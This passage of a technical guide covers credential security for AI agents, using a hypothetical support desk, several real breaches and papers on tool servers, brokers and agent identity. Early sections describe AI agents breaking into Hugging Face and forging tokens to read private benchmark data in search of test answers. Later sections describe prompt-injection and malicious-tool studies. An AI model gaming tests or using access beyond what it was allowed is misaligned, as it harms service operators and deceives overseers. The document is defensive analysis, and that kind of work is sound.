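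Delinea, which sells products that manage access to credentials, presents the intrusion as a chain of credential thefts. It counts 12 steps, of which ten were reads and two created tokens from material the agents had already read. That framing suits its business and plays down the software flaws that let the agents in. But the later steps support the argument, because reading a stored VPN key and logging in with it requires no further software flaw.

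Accounts differ on how the tokens forged with the signing key were used. According to Delinea, investigators saw them used only to read the agents' own private datasets. OpenAI's report describes an agent using one to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. The file belonged to a cybersecurity benchmark the agents were trying to solve. OpenAI's account is more likely to be right because the company could examine its agents' records.

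The agents did little damage to customers compared with the access they had. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), they accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected to such benchmarks. The agents were looking for test answers. An attacker who wanted to tamper with popular models or steal customers' data could have used many of the same credentials.

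Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing and rebuilt the compromised machines. It revoked and replaced the affected credentials, including the signing key, then began replacing others as a precaution. It also recommended that users replace their access tokens. When OpenAI later found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

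### Loading files where there is nothing to steal

Delinea suggests estimating the risk of a worker that opens untrusted files by counting the credentials stored in its files, since anyone who finds a flaw that lets them read those files gets at least that many. The surest way to reduce that number is to give the worker no standing credentials, meaning ones that stay available between jobs.

For a dataset host or the support desk's indexing program, this takes two programs. A dispatcher holds the storage and database credentials but never opens the contents of an upload. For each upload, it starts a fresh worker, gives it a copy of that one file, and collects the result. The worker has no environment secrets, no Kubernetes token and no outgoing network connection. It also can't reach the cloud metadata service, which Hugging Face blocked for all its workloads after the intrusion. Delinea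 considers blocking that service the most valuable fix because the agents used it to take their first step from a worker to the wider cluster.

An attacker could still take over the worker with a malicious file, but would find only that file and the worker's code. The dispatcher deletes the worker when the job ends, so a compromised worker doesn't process the next customer's file. The dispatcher must treat the worker's output as untrusted, because a malicious file could also produce output designed to exploit the program that reads it. An attacker might also escape the worker's isolation, which the sandbox must be designed to prevent.

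The same arrangement works for embeddings. The company keeps a fixed copy of one model and runs it in a worker without credentials. The database then receives finished embeddings and never needs to load a model. Converting each ticket in a separate worker adds some delay, but the desk indexes tickets in the background, so customers wouldn't notice.

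## What do third-party APIs and tool servers add to the risk?

The support desk can keep credentials away from workers on its own machines, but it can't control how an outside company stores them. Its agents depend on outside companies for payments and source code, and each company accepts either a static API key or an OAuth token.

An employee usually creates a static key on the service's settings page and copies it into the agent's configuration. With OAuth, the account's owner grants one program certain kinds of access and can later revoke it without affecting other programs.

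### What happens after someone clicks "Allow"

Suppose the desk's manager buys a chat agent from an outside vendor, and the agent needs to look up customers in an online records service.

1. The vendor's website sends the manager's browser to the records service with a list of the scopes it wants. A scope is a named permission, such as reading customer records or changing them.
2. The manager signs in to the records service, which shows a consent screen with the vendor's name and the scopes. The vendor never sees the password.
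3. If the manager agrees, the service sends the browser back to the vendor with a short-lived code.
4. The vendor's server exchanges the code for an access token and often a refresh token.
5. The agent attaches the access token to each request, and the records service checks that the token's scopes cover what the agent is asking for.
6. When the access token expires, the vendor's server uses the refresh token to get a new one. The manager doesn't have to be there.

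A stolen refresh token can keep working until someone revokes it. The records service normally also requires the vendor's server to send its own secret before it issues a new token, but an intruder in the vendor's systems may find the refresh token and the secret stored together.

According to Arcade, which sells software for AI agents, an agent platform often doesn't know which tools a user will want, so it asks for broad scopes. Its agents also work while users are away, so it keeps everyone's refresh tokens on its own servers. An intruder who steals those tokens can get into every customer's accounts, and the intruder's requests look like the platform's to the services that issued the tokens.

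### Salesloft Drift: one vendor, more than 700 organisations

Many customers of Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their sales and support records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's investigation of the attack that followed. From 8 August until at least 18 August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export data about customers' accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases.

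The attackers then searched the exports for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data service. Google's investigators believe the attackers mainly wanted these credentials. Support cases are a good place to look for them for the same reason as old tickets in a vector database.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though not all of them necessarily lost data. Salesforce gives no number in its *Security Advisories* (2025), but it agrees with Google that the core Salesforce platform had no flaw. Salesforce accepted the tokens because they were valid. Google's account doesn't mention prompt injection, and the attackers didn't need to trick the chat agent once they had its tokens.

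It took three weeks to cut off all the access:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 August | Earliest known theft from Salesforce |
| 9 August | Attackers use tokens for another integration, Drift Email, to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens |
| 27 August | Salesforce announces that it has disabled its connection to Drift |
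| 28 August | Salesforce disables all Salesloft integrations; Google announces that it has revoked the Drift Email tokens |
| 7 September | Salesforce restores the Salesloft integrations except Drift, according to Henry Martin of the news site Salesforce Ben |

Revoking the tokens centrally protected hundreds of organisations without waiting for each one to act. But in its first report, on 26 August, Google repeated Salesloft's view that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. Two days later, Google told all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. IT Brew (2025) reports that customers also had to replace the API keys that linked Drift to other applications. Victims themselves had to find and replace the passwords and AWS keys in the exported records.

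### Context.ai: a supplier that Vercel didn't know it had

A similar theft involved Context.ai's AI Office Suite, a consumer product released in June 2025 whose agents could act in users' other applications. According to the company's *Security Update* (2026), an intruder got into its AWS environment in March 2026 and probably took some users' OAuth tokens. Trend Micro traces the intrusion to credential-stealing malware at Context.ai around February.

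At least one of those users worked at Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications. The employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's Google Workspace settings permitted. Vercel (2026) describes what the attacker did next:

1. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account.
2. That account gave access to the employee's Vercel account, and from there to Vercel's internal systems.
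3. There the attacker decrypted environment variables belonging to a limited number of customers. Vercel can store variables marked "sensitive" so that nobody can read them back, but these were not marked.

Vercel told customers to replace any API keys, database credentials and other secrets in the exposed variables. It also warned that deleting a Vercel project doesn't cancel the secrets that were in it.

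Context.ai detected the March intrusion, hired investigators and shut down the AWS environment. It learned about the stolen tokens only in April, partly from Vercel. Shutting down the environment didn't cancel those tokens, which Google had issued. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, so a review of Vercel's official suppliers would have missed Context.ai, but a list of the outside applications that Vercel employees had authorised in Google Workspace would have included it.

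Security companies are vulnerable to this too. In June 2026, Klue, a market intelligence platform, noticed an intrusion into the systems that connect it to customers' other software. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that the intruder reached customers' data in Salesforce and other sales platforms. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that at least five cybersecurity companies confirmed the breach affected them.

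### What MCP's rules do about stolen and misdirected tokens

A tool server can hold tokens for many users, as Drift did. The 28 July version of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) builds on the OAuth flow above. Authorisation remains optional, and under the specification, local servers that communicate directly with the agent's program should take credentials from their environment. The rules below therefore mainly protect remote servers that implement them.

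**Each token is for one server.** When an agent's program requests a token, it must name the tool server it wants to use. That server must reject any token issued for a different one. If the operator of the support desk's ticket-search server turned dishonest, they couldn't use the tokens sent to that server to access the billing server. A thief could still use a stolen token at the server it was issued for. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), this restriction also depends on support from the authorisation server, which issues the tokens.

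**A server must not pass on a client's token.** The billing tool server receives a token from the agent and then has to call the payments company. If it forwarded the same token, the payments company might wrongly assume that the tool server had checked it, and the payments company's logs could show the wrong caller. The tool server must instead use a separate token from the payments company. This separates the agent's access to the tool server from the tool server's access to the payments company, but the tool server now stores credentials that an attacker would want to steal.

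**A proxy must ask the user about each new program.** Some tool servers are proxies that connect many agent programs to one outside service. If the outside service knows the proxy by a single fixed identity, the proxy can become a confused deputy, as Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains:

1. A user connects through the proxy in the normal way, and the outside service leaves a cookie in the user's browser to remember the approval.
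2. An attacker registers a program with the same proxy and sends the user a link that starts a new login.
3. The user clicks. The outside service sees the cookie and the proxy's familiar identity, so it skips the consent screen.
4. The proxy sends its login code to the attacker's program, which exchanges it for a token with the user's access.

The user approved the proxy but not the attacker's program. The proxy must therefore show its own consent screen for each program before contacting the outside service, and check that the return address exactly matches the registered one. The July specification discourages the automatic registration this attack relies on, but some proxies still support it.

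MCP's approach to scopes is weaker. A server should specify which scopes a request needs, so that the program can start with few and add more later. If the server doesn't specify them, the program requests every scope on the server's published list. According to the MCP guidance, a general-purpose program can't judge which scopes matter, so the user and the authorisation server should decide. The "Allow All" at Vercel is a reason to doubt that users will choose carefully.

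Permissions also build up over time. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that agents' tasks can run for a long time and need new privileges along the way, so under the July version, programs should keep their earlier scopes when they request more. A program that does this can finish a long task with a much broader token than it started with.

A malicious tool server can also attack during login. The agent's program has to fetch several web addresses that the server supplies, and one of them could point to the cloud metadata service. The guidance recommends that programs refuse to fetch internal addresses.

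### Static keys and the Smithery flaw

Many tool servers don't use OAuth to reach the service behind them. GitGuardian reports that most rely on long-lived credentials such as ordinary API keys, though it gives no count. These keys are easy to set up but often badly protected. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes a community-made server for the design tool Figma that saved the user's token in a file that other accounts on the same computer could read. Pluto Security's *How We Made a GitLab MCP Server Hand Us Its Own Access* describes a server whose example configuration accepted connections without a login. Anyone on the same network could use the server to read its GitLab token, which in Pluto Security's scenario gave write access to every repository.

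With a remote tool server, the user has to send the key to someone else's machine. GitGuardian notes that the server's owner and the hosting company, which can be different parties, may both see it.

Smithery listed and hosted tool servers. In June 2025, GitGuardian's researchers found a flaw that put thousands of hosted servers at risk. Developers submitted their code with a settings file naming the folder to build from. Smithery didn't check that this folder was inside the developer's own project, so the researchers could name the folder above the project. That folder was the home directory of the account that built everyone's servers, and it contained a token for Fly.io, the cloud company where Smithery ran them.

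Smithery needed that token only to store finished software packages, but Fly.io used the same type of token for controlling machines, and this one allowed both. Its holder could run commands on 3,243 applications, most of them hosted tool servers. The researchers recorded the traffic to one server and saw a customer's API key for a search service.

GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the token the next day and finished the fix on 15 June. Nobody found evidence that attackers had used the flaw. GitGuardian estimates that thousands of customers' keys could have leaked. The company sells tools for finding exposed secrets, but the commands it ran on Smithery's machines are strong evidence that the access was real. A token limited to storing packages would have kept the researchers from running those commands.

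### Can a scanner spot a malicious tool?

Some tools are written to do harm, like the malicious skills on SkillsMP. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily an attacker could mass-produce such tools with a coding model.

The model writes a tool that performs one of 13 harmful actions, such as reading saved credentials, sending files to an outside server or deleting the agent's memory. A separate program runs the tool in a controlled environment to check that the harmful action works. It also rejects tools whose structure is too similar to that of earlier ones, and the model tries again with that feedback. This produced 1,300 malicious tools, 100 for each action.

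The researchers then hid harmful code inside 5,727 real tools from public directories. They ran 130 of these by hand, and all of them did both their advertised job and the harm. The safety training of the seven models tested didn't prevent any of the 13 actions. With the commercial models, a working malicious tool cost an average of 1.3 to 3.3 cents.

The table shows how six scanners handled two kinds of hidden code, and how often they raised false alarms on 1,147 repositories of harmless tools. The false-alarm rates combine the paper's separate results for 11 categories of tool.

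| Scanner | Missed code that reads credentials | Missed code that sends files out | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Bandit | 5% | 13% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 61% | 60% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 67% | 49% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 90% | 20% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 71% | 36% | 36% |
| All six together | 4% | 8% | 66% |

Using all six scanners together catches almost every malicious tool but also flags two-thirds of harmless repositories. If 0.5% of tools are malicious, as in the SkillsMP sample, a directory of 10,000 tools contains about 50 malicious ones. The six scanners would catch about 48 of those that read credentials and also flag roughly 6,500 harmless tools, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be correct. The paper reports 81% overall accuracy for the combination, but the test had about six malicious tools for every harmless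 repository.

Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Code that reads a credentials file isn't necessarily malicious, because legitimate tools often do this to get their own keys. Hu and colleagues suggest comparing what a tool does with its described purpose. They made all the malicious tools in the study themselves, so scanners may do better or worse against tools from real attackers. They didn't test how many people would install the tools.

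A local tool normally runs with the same file access as the agent. The MCP guidance therefore recommends running local tool servers in a sandbox with very few permissions by default, which limits the damage when a scanner misses something.

### What the buyer can choose, and what only the provider can offer

The support desk can reduce its risk from outside services, but most of its options depend on what the provider has built.

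| Protection | What the support desk can do | What the provider has to offer |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scopes | Refuse permissions the agent doesn't need | Separate scopes for different data and actions |
| One grant per user | Connect each employee's account, not an administrator's | Tokens limited to what that user can see |
| Separate read and write access | Give the ticket reader read-only access | A read-only token or key |
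| Short-lived tokens | Choose the shortest practical session limit | Tokens that expire, and refresh tokens that change with each use |
| Quick cancellation | Keep a list of approved applications and remove unused ones | A way to cancel one grant, or all of a vendor's grants at once |

One grant per user helps most when a thief gets a single token. If the manager connects the chat agent with an administrator's account, that one token may open every customer's record. With separate grants, a stolen token opens only what one employee can see. An intruder who steals the vendor's whole token store, as at Salesloft, still gets everything that any of those employees can see. Separate grants also let the desk cancel one employee's connection without interrupting the others.

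The desk can also decide which outside applications employees may authorise. An administrator who required approval for new applications could have stopped the "Allow All" grant at Vercel before any token existed.

But the desk can't create a scope that the provider doesn't offer. If the payments company issues only one kind of key, for both looking up charges and sending refunds, even an agent that only needs to look up a charge has to use a key that can send money. A narrower scope still usually covers a type of action rather than a particular case, so a token that permits refunds may permit them to anyone. The provider also decides whether refresh tokens change with each use. Changing them helps reveal theft, because if a thief and the vendor both use the same refresh token, the service receives it twice and can cancel the grant. MCP requires refresh tokens to change with each use for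 programs that can't store a secret securely, such as those on users' computers, but it only recommends that access tokens be short-lived.

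## How can an agent use a credential it never holds?

The support desk can't limit what the payments company's key permits, but it can keep the key away from the billing agent, which only needs the refund to go through. A credential broker does this by adding the key to the agent's outgoing request.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a simpler, early version of the company's hosted agents that ran Claude's code in the same container as the credentials. An attacker could expose the credentials just by using a prompt injection to get Claude to read its own environment. Narrower tokens would have limited the damage, but Anthropic would have had to guess what an increasingly capable model couldn't do with them. It instead put the tokens out of the container's reach.

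### One refund through a broker

Suppose the billing agent has to refund the customer who was charged twice.

1. An administrator has already stored the payments key in the broker, along with the payments company's network address.
2. The billing agent writes the refund request. Where the key belongs, it puts a placeholder, a string that stands for the key but opens nothing. In other designs, such as Corvic's, it only names a connector, which is the broker's record of a service and its credential.
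3. The broker identifies the agent and checks that the request is going to the payments company. Some brokers check more. The one that Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe also checks the path and the structure of the request, and refuses a bad request before using the key.
4. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request over an encrypted connection.
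5. The payments company makes the refund and replies.
6. The broker masks any copy of the key it finds in the reply and passes the rest to the agent.

The agent's scripts, logs and messages can then contain only the placeholder. This interrupts the five-stage chain near its start.

### The key must go only to its own service

The destination check in step 3, called origin binding, ensures that the broker attaches a credential only to requests for the service it belongs to. Without this check, a hijacked agent could send the placeholder to an attacker's server, and the broker would replace it with the real key on the way.

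Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains that developers can either list the permitted hosts for each credential or choose an "unrestricted" setting. Under that setting, according to Anthropic's developer reference, only the sandbox's network policy limits where the secret can go. Pluto Security, which praises the vaults as the system's strongest security property, notes that the default network policy allows access to the whole internet. A developer who combined that default with the "unrestricted" setting would have no limit on which hosts could receive the secret.

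The credential's position in the request matters too. By default, Anthropic's broker replaces placeholders in both the headers and the body. Suppose a hijacked engineering agent posts a public comment containing the repository key's placeholder on the code-hosting service. The destination is permitted, so the broker could put the real key in the comment. Anthropic recommends replacing placeholders only in headers, where most services expect the key.

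A program may also be able to get around a check on the destination. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* explains that a web request names its destination twice, first unencrypted as the encrypted connection starts and again inside the encrypted request. A program can give an approved name first and a different one inside, which may send the request to another site on the same infrastructure. Vercel's customers can prevent this with a rule that overwrites the inner name.

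Vercel's rules for particular paths can also mislead, because they control only where the credential goes. A request that matches no rule still reaches the permitted service without the credential, unless the administrator adds a final rule that rejects it.

### Proxy, tool server or vault?

Developers can keep stored credentials out of an agent's files in three ways, but only two of them, a network proxy and a tool server, also keep the credentials out of its runtime.

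**A network proxy** adds the credential to outgoing requests. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes one that runs on the developer's computer, outside the agent's sandbox. Cloudflare (2026) offers a similar service for sandboxes in its cloud, as does OpenAI for the containers where its models run commands. Anthropic's deployment guide lists open-source programs that can do this, including Envoy.

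Existing command-line tools usually work with a proxy without modification. But the proxy, like a model gateway, has to decrypt the requests it changes, so the agent's runtime must trust the proxy's certificate. Some programs also ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly.

A proxy can't easily help with services that require a signature calculated from the secret instead of the secret itself, as Amazon's cloud services do. The program in the sandbox would calculate the signature from the placeholder, and the service would reject it.

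**A tool server** avoids these problems by making the authenticated call itself. When Claude uses an MCP tool in Anthropic's hosted system, a separate program fetches the user's token from a vault and contacts the outside service. Amazon's AgentCore Gateway can also reach services on a user's behalf, according to AWS's *Setting up Outbound Auth*. AWS explains that one of the gateway's newer options passes on the token it received, so that option doesn't hide the token from the caller.

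A tool server can also limit which actions an agent can take. In Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, an agent pushes code by presenting a limited credential to a Git proxy. The proxy checks that the push goes only to the permitted branch, then attaches the real token. The disadvantage is that somebody has to write and maintain a specialised tool for each service.

*Scaling Managed Agents* describes a weaker arrangement for Git, in which a setup program adds the repository's token to the local Git remote. Anthropic writes that the agent never handles the token, but Git often keeps such settings in a file that other programs can read. This is safe only if something else hides the token from code in the sandbox.

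**A vault that hands over the secret** stores it safely until the agent needs it. *AI Identity* (2026) gives the example of HashiCorp Vault 1.21, where an agent can log in with a workload identity and then retrieve the secrets for its task. A workload identity is issued to a running program so that it can prove what it is without a stored secret. The agent therefore doesn't need a password to open the vault, but a hijacked agent can copy any secret it retrieves.

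A product can mix these designs. NVIDIA's open-source OpenShell adds model providers' keys in a router outside the sandbox, but passes credentials for other services into the sandbox as environment variables. An intruder in the sandbox would find no usable model key but might find a GitHub token.

| | Network proxy | Tool server | Vault that hands over the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent's runtime contains | A placeholder or nothing | Access to a set of tools | The real credential |
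| What sends the request to the service | The agent's program, through the proxy | The tool server | The agent's program |
| Main advantage | Works with many existing programs | Can restrict each action closely | Works with almost any service |
| Main drawback | Must decrypt traffic | Needs a tool for each service | A hijacked agent can copy the credential |

### Sixteen probes of one vault

In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues tested their own company's vault in two experiments. In each, they ran code in Corvic's sandbox with access to a single connector, one for GitHub and the other for FRED, a source of economic data.

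The researchers set the expected result of each probe in advance. The positive control was a request to GitHub, which had to succeed even though the code supplied no credential. The negative controls were requests to OpenAI's API and to three echo services, which send back whatever request they receive. The echoed requests had to contain no credential, and OpenAI's API had to return a missing-key error. Without the positive control, a vault that never attached the key to any request would have looked secure.

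The code also searched for secrets in 20 environment variables, 12 common file locations and its own request headers, and tried to reach two cloud metadata services. All 16 probes, in seven security domains, had the expected outcome.

The FRED connector didn't work because the vault put the key in a header, but FRED requires it in the web address. No secret leaked, and the researchers scored security separately from whether connectors worked, so this failure doesn't contradict the 16 successes. However, only the GitHub experiment had a working positive control.

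The results are good evidence that the basic mechanism worked for GitHub, but 16 chosen probes can't show how often it would fail. The echo services were not approved destinations, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an approved service sends a key back. It also didn't cover redirects, theft of refresh tokens or a compromised destination.

Kenney and colleagues then scored eight threats with and without the vault. Each score is likelihood times impact, both rated from 1 to 5, so the maximum is 25.

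| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the runtime | 20 | 4 |
| Over-privileged connector | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

These scores are the judgements of people who sell the vault, not measurements. Over-privileged connectors and prompt injection have the highest remaining scores, which makes sense because the vault hides a credential without reducing what it permits. The paper also describes them as the two threats that improve least, but the score for misconfiguration falls by only 3 points. The low score for pasted secrets depends on people using the connector, since a vault can't stop someone from typing a key into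 a chat.

Jin and colleagues provide some evidence from outside the industry. They prompted an agent to reveal its API key, and the key leaked in every trial of two systems that gave the agent direct access, but in no trial with their broker. The broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a local web request. The researchers also told agents to misuse credentials, but no attempt succeeded in any system, even those without a broker, so that test can't show whether the broker prevents misuse.

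### No secrets in the agents, five in the broker

At the support desk, the broker would hold all five outside secrets and the four agents would hold none, so the number of agent-secret pairs would fall from 10 to 0.

The ten pairs become ten rules in the broker, such as "the billing agent may use the payments key". To apply them, the broker has to identify the calling agent. The company could give each agent a credential that works only at the broker, or let the operating system identify the calling process, as Jin and colleagues do.

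If an attacker now takes over the ticket reader, there are no outside secrets to steal. The attacker can still read customer records through the broker, but only while in control of the agent, so the company can end that access by shutting the agent down. Before, a stolen database password would have kept working until somebody cancelled it.

Careless settings can undo the separation. Docker makes a stored service key available to every sandbox by default. In Anthropic's hosted system, credentials apply to every thread of a multi-agent session, but an agent can use a tool server's credential only if its own definition lists that server. If the desk let all four agents use all five credentials, an attacker could again use any service through any agent, even though no agent held a secret.

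### One place to guard, or one prize?

Keeping every credential in one place makes them easier to manage. The company renews five credentials instead of ten and can record every use in one log. When an administrator changes a key in Anthropic's vault, running agents use the new one on their next call, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment where an audit found credentials scattered through start-up scripts, project folders and configuration files that any user could read. A proxy beside each agent removed the need for those copies.

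A broker is risky because an intruder who controls it gets every credential it holds. Jin and colleagues call their own broker a "high-value target". The thefts at LiteLLM and Hugging Face show the danger, and LiteLLM is on Anthropic's list of programs that can inject credentials. A broker failure would also stop all four agents.

Suppose each agent's runtime has the same chance p of a break-in during a year, and the broker has a chance b. With separate environments and no broker, the expected number of secret copies stolen is (1 + 3 + 3 + 3) × p = 10p. With a broker it is 5b, so the broker reduces the average number stolen if b is less than 2p.

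That should be easy to achieve, because the agents read strangers' messages and run code that a model has just written, while the broker runs fixed code and doesn't follow instructions in text. But the average doesn't reflect the worst case, which is worse with a broker. A break-in at the broker exposes all five secrets at once, compared with at most three for a break-in at one separate agent.

The company could reduce the worst case by giving the payments key its own broker. It could also run a small broker beside each agent with only that agent's secrets, but it would then again have ten copies to renew. For a desk this size, one broker for payments and another for everything else is a reasonable compromise, as long as an intruder can't easily move from one to the other.

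### Making the broker harder to break into

A broker is useful only if the agents can't reach inside it. In *Security boundaries in agentic architectures*, Ubl and Arora (2026) recommend running the program that controls the agent in one environment and the code the agent writes in another, with a proxy outside the code's environment. If the program and the code share a sandbox, the code can use the proxy as freely as the agent can. They wrote the article for Vercel, which sells such sandboxes.

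The separation can also fail if the agent can change the program that fetches the key. Docker's proxy can run a helper program on the developer's computer to fetch a key from a password manager. Docker warns developers to keep such helpers out of folders the sandbox can write to, because the agent could change a helper there and the computer would run the changed version outside the sandbox.

The agent should also have no easier route than going through the broker. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes three ways to stop an agent's built-in tools from bypassing a gateway: checking the configuration for such tools, blocking every other network route, and keeping secrets only on the gateway. It ranks the last as the strongest because a tool that bypasses the gateway then has no secret to use.

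The broker's own storage needs protection too. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) doesn't count encryption as protection against a storage breach if the unlocking key is kept in the same place, which was the weakness of n8n's default set-up. In its design, unlocking a secret requires a key from the user's own authenticator, such as a security device. The user approves one exact operation, and the broker can use the secret only for that. This protects well against a hijacked agent, but approving every routine refund would be tedious.

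Neither measure protects a secret while the broker is using it, because an attacker with full control of the machine could read it from the broker's memory. Jin and colleagues exclude that attack from their basic design. Both teams suggest hardware enclaves like the one in AEGIS. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping the keys in hardware and having trusted software, rather than the agent, choose which service each key is for. This would protect keys that sign requests, but a service that accepts only an ordinary API key still has to receive the key itself.

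The broker must also keep secrets out of its logs. Kenney and colleagues recommend removing authorisation headers, cookies and secrets in web addresses, but keeping the connector's name and the broker's decision for investigators.

### What a broker leaves open

A hijacked billing agent can still ask the broker for a refund to the wrong person. The request comes from the right agent, goes to the right company and has the correct format, so the broker adds the key. Ubl and Arora accept that their proxy prevents secrets from being stolen but not from being misused while the system is running. Preventing this misuse requires a narrower credential or a separate check on the action.

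Some ways of hiding a key still give the agent a lot of power. By default, Docker can give a sandbox access to the developer's SSH agent, a program that signs login requests without revealing the private key. Code in the sandbox can't copy the key but can ask for signatures. Jin and colleagues rejected this approach for their broker because misuse of such a channel is hard to limit. Their broker runs a few approved commands itself instead.

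A permitted service can also send a secret back, for example in an error message that repeats the request. Docker's proxy scans replies for custom secrets, both in their original form and in several common encodings, but Docker warns that this "cannot guarantee" secrecy. The proxy would miss a key that the service splits across two fields, and it doesn't inspect WebSocket messages, which some services use for live connections.

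Anthropic replaces placeholders only in outgoing requests, so if a program uses a stored secret to obtain a session token, the token arrives in the sandbox unmasked. Anthropic advises developers to exchange the secret for a token themselves and store that token in the vault.

OpenAI states that raw secrets don't appear in the model's context, yet one of its examples sends a test secret to an echo service and has the model report what comes back. With a real key, secrecy would depend on something removing the key from the reply before the model receives it. Another example on the same page is safer because it has the model report only the response's status code.

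Ordinary data can also leave through a permitted service. The engineering agent may need to contact the code-hosting service, but an attacker may have an account there too. Without ever seeing a key, a hijacked agent could copy customers' tickets into a repository the attacker can read. OpenAI therefore advises developers to permit only domains that attackers can't use to receive stolen data. This is difficult when the agent's work depends on a service that anyone can join.

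## How should one agent pass authority to another?

A broker can ensure that the payments key goes only to the payments company, but it can't determine why the billing agent is requesting a refund. An employee may have ordered it, or a line in a customer's ticket may have misled the orchestrator. Either way, the billing agent has received a request from the orchestrator to send money.

### What a fellow agent's message proves

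The orchestrator's message is only text, which its model wrote after reading other text, some of it from strangers. A field that names the sender adds little protection. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes attackers who alter such fields, and others who intercept messages between agents and add instructions to them. Encryption and signatures can stop both, but they don't help when an attacker has misled the orchestrator, because the message still comes from the orchestrator.

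*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) measured how readily agents carry out such requests. It tested 18 models current in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each attack tried to make an agent with a command-line tool install malware on a test machine.

| How the malicious command arrived | Models that ran it at least once |
|---|---|
| In the user's own prompt | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
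| Hidden in a document that the agent retrieved | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| From another agent, which had retrieved the document | 18 of 18 (100%) |

Llama 4 refused a command when it came from the user or a document, but ran the same command when another agent passed it on. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 refused it when it came from a document, but not when it came from another agent.

The percentages are the share of models that were vulnerable, not the share of attacks that succeeded. The researchers tried six prompts up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. Still, the most effective prompt in the two-agent test worked on every model.

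Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents more than they trust people, but their experiment changed more than who sent the command. The second agent's only job was to carry out what the first one sent, and it received the command without the pushy text that had accompanied it in the document. It may have complied simply because the message looked less suspicious.

A smaller test on three of the models suggests that the second agent's tool mattered at least as much as the sender. The attack failed on all three when the tool could only check whether a network address responds, because the agent picked out the address and ignored the malicious command. The attack worked on all three again when the agent had a file-search tool that can also run commands.

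These models are old, so it's unclear how often current models would comply. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* quotes lower figures from the same study (41.2%, 52.9% and 82.4%). Those figures match 7, 9 and 14 of 17 models and probably come from an earlier version. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also cites earlier experiments, including one in which a single doctored image spread between agents until it had compromised more than a million.

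An attacker who controls one agent can use its normal messages to reach the others, according to the survey. The billing agent therefore needs, in addition to the message, something that ordinary software can check.

### An identity without a stored secret

The software first has to know which agent is calling. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and rights, tied to the person or system that operates it. Workload identity lets an agent prove its identity without a stored password, which would be one more secret that could leak.

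NIST's main example is SPIFFE, an open standard whose full name is Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. A typical set-up works as follows:

1. An administrator registers a rule, such as "the program that runs as the operating-system user *billing* on this server is the billing agent".
2. When the billing agent starts, it asks an identity service on the same machine for its identity. It presents no password.
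3. The identity service asks the operating system which process is calling and compares the answer with the rules. On Kubernetes, it can also check which container the process runs in.
4. If a rule matches, the service gives the agent a signed document that contains its name. This is either a certificate with a matching private key or a signed token.
5. The document soon expires, and the service supplies a new one.

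An attacker who reads the agent's settings file finds no permanent credentials. But the identity belongs to a process, so two agents in one process share it. The desk still needs the separate user accounts or containers that keep one agent from reading another's environment variables. The identity also can't show whether a prompt injection is steering the agent.

### Whose name is on the request?

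Once the billing agent has an identity, the company has to decide how the agent should act for an employee. The simplest way is to give it the employee's own token. In *Your Agent Is Impersonating You*, Darinor (2026) describes an agent that exports a customer list at 2 a.m. because it followed instructions on a web page. The logs show an employee with valid access making an ordinary export, and no field records that a machine did it. According to Darinor, most agent systems still work this way.

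*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, nobody can tell the agent from the person within the rights that the token covers. In delegation, the token identifies both the person and the agent acting for them. Darinor reports that the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, recommended in October 2025 that agents use delegation instead of impersonation.

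*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* dates from January 2020 and is also known as RFC 8693. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, approved it well before today's agents existed. It lets a program trade one token for another at an authorisation server. The request can contain:

- a subject token, which identifies the person on whose behalf the program is asking;
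- an actor token, which identifies the program that will act;
- an audience, which is the service where the new token should work;
- a scope, which lists the kinds of action it should allow.

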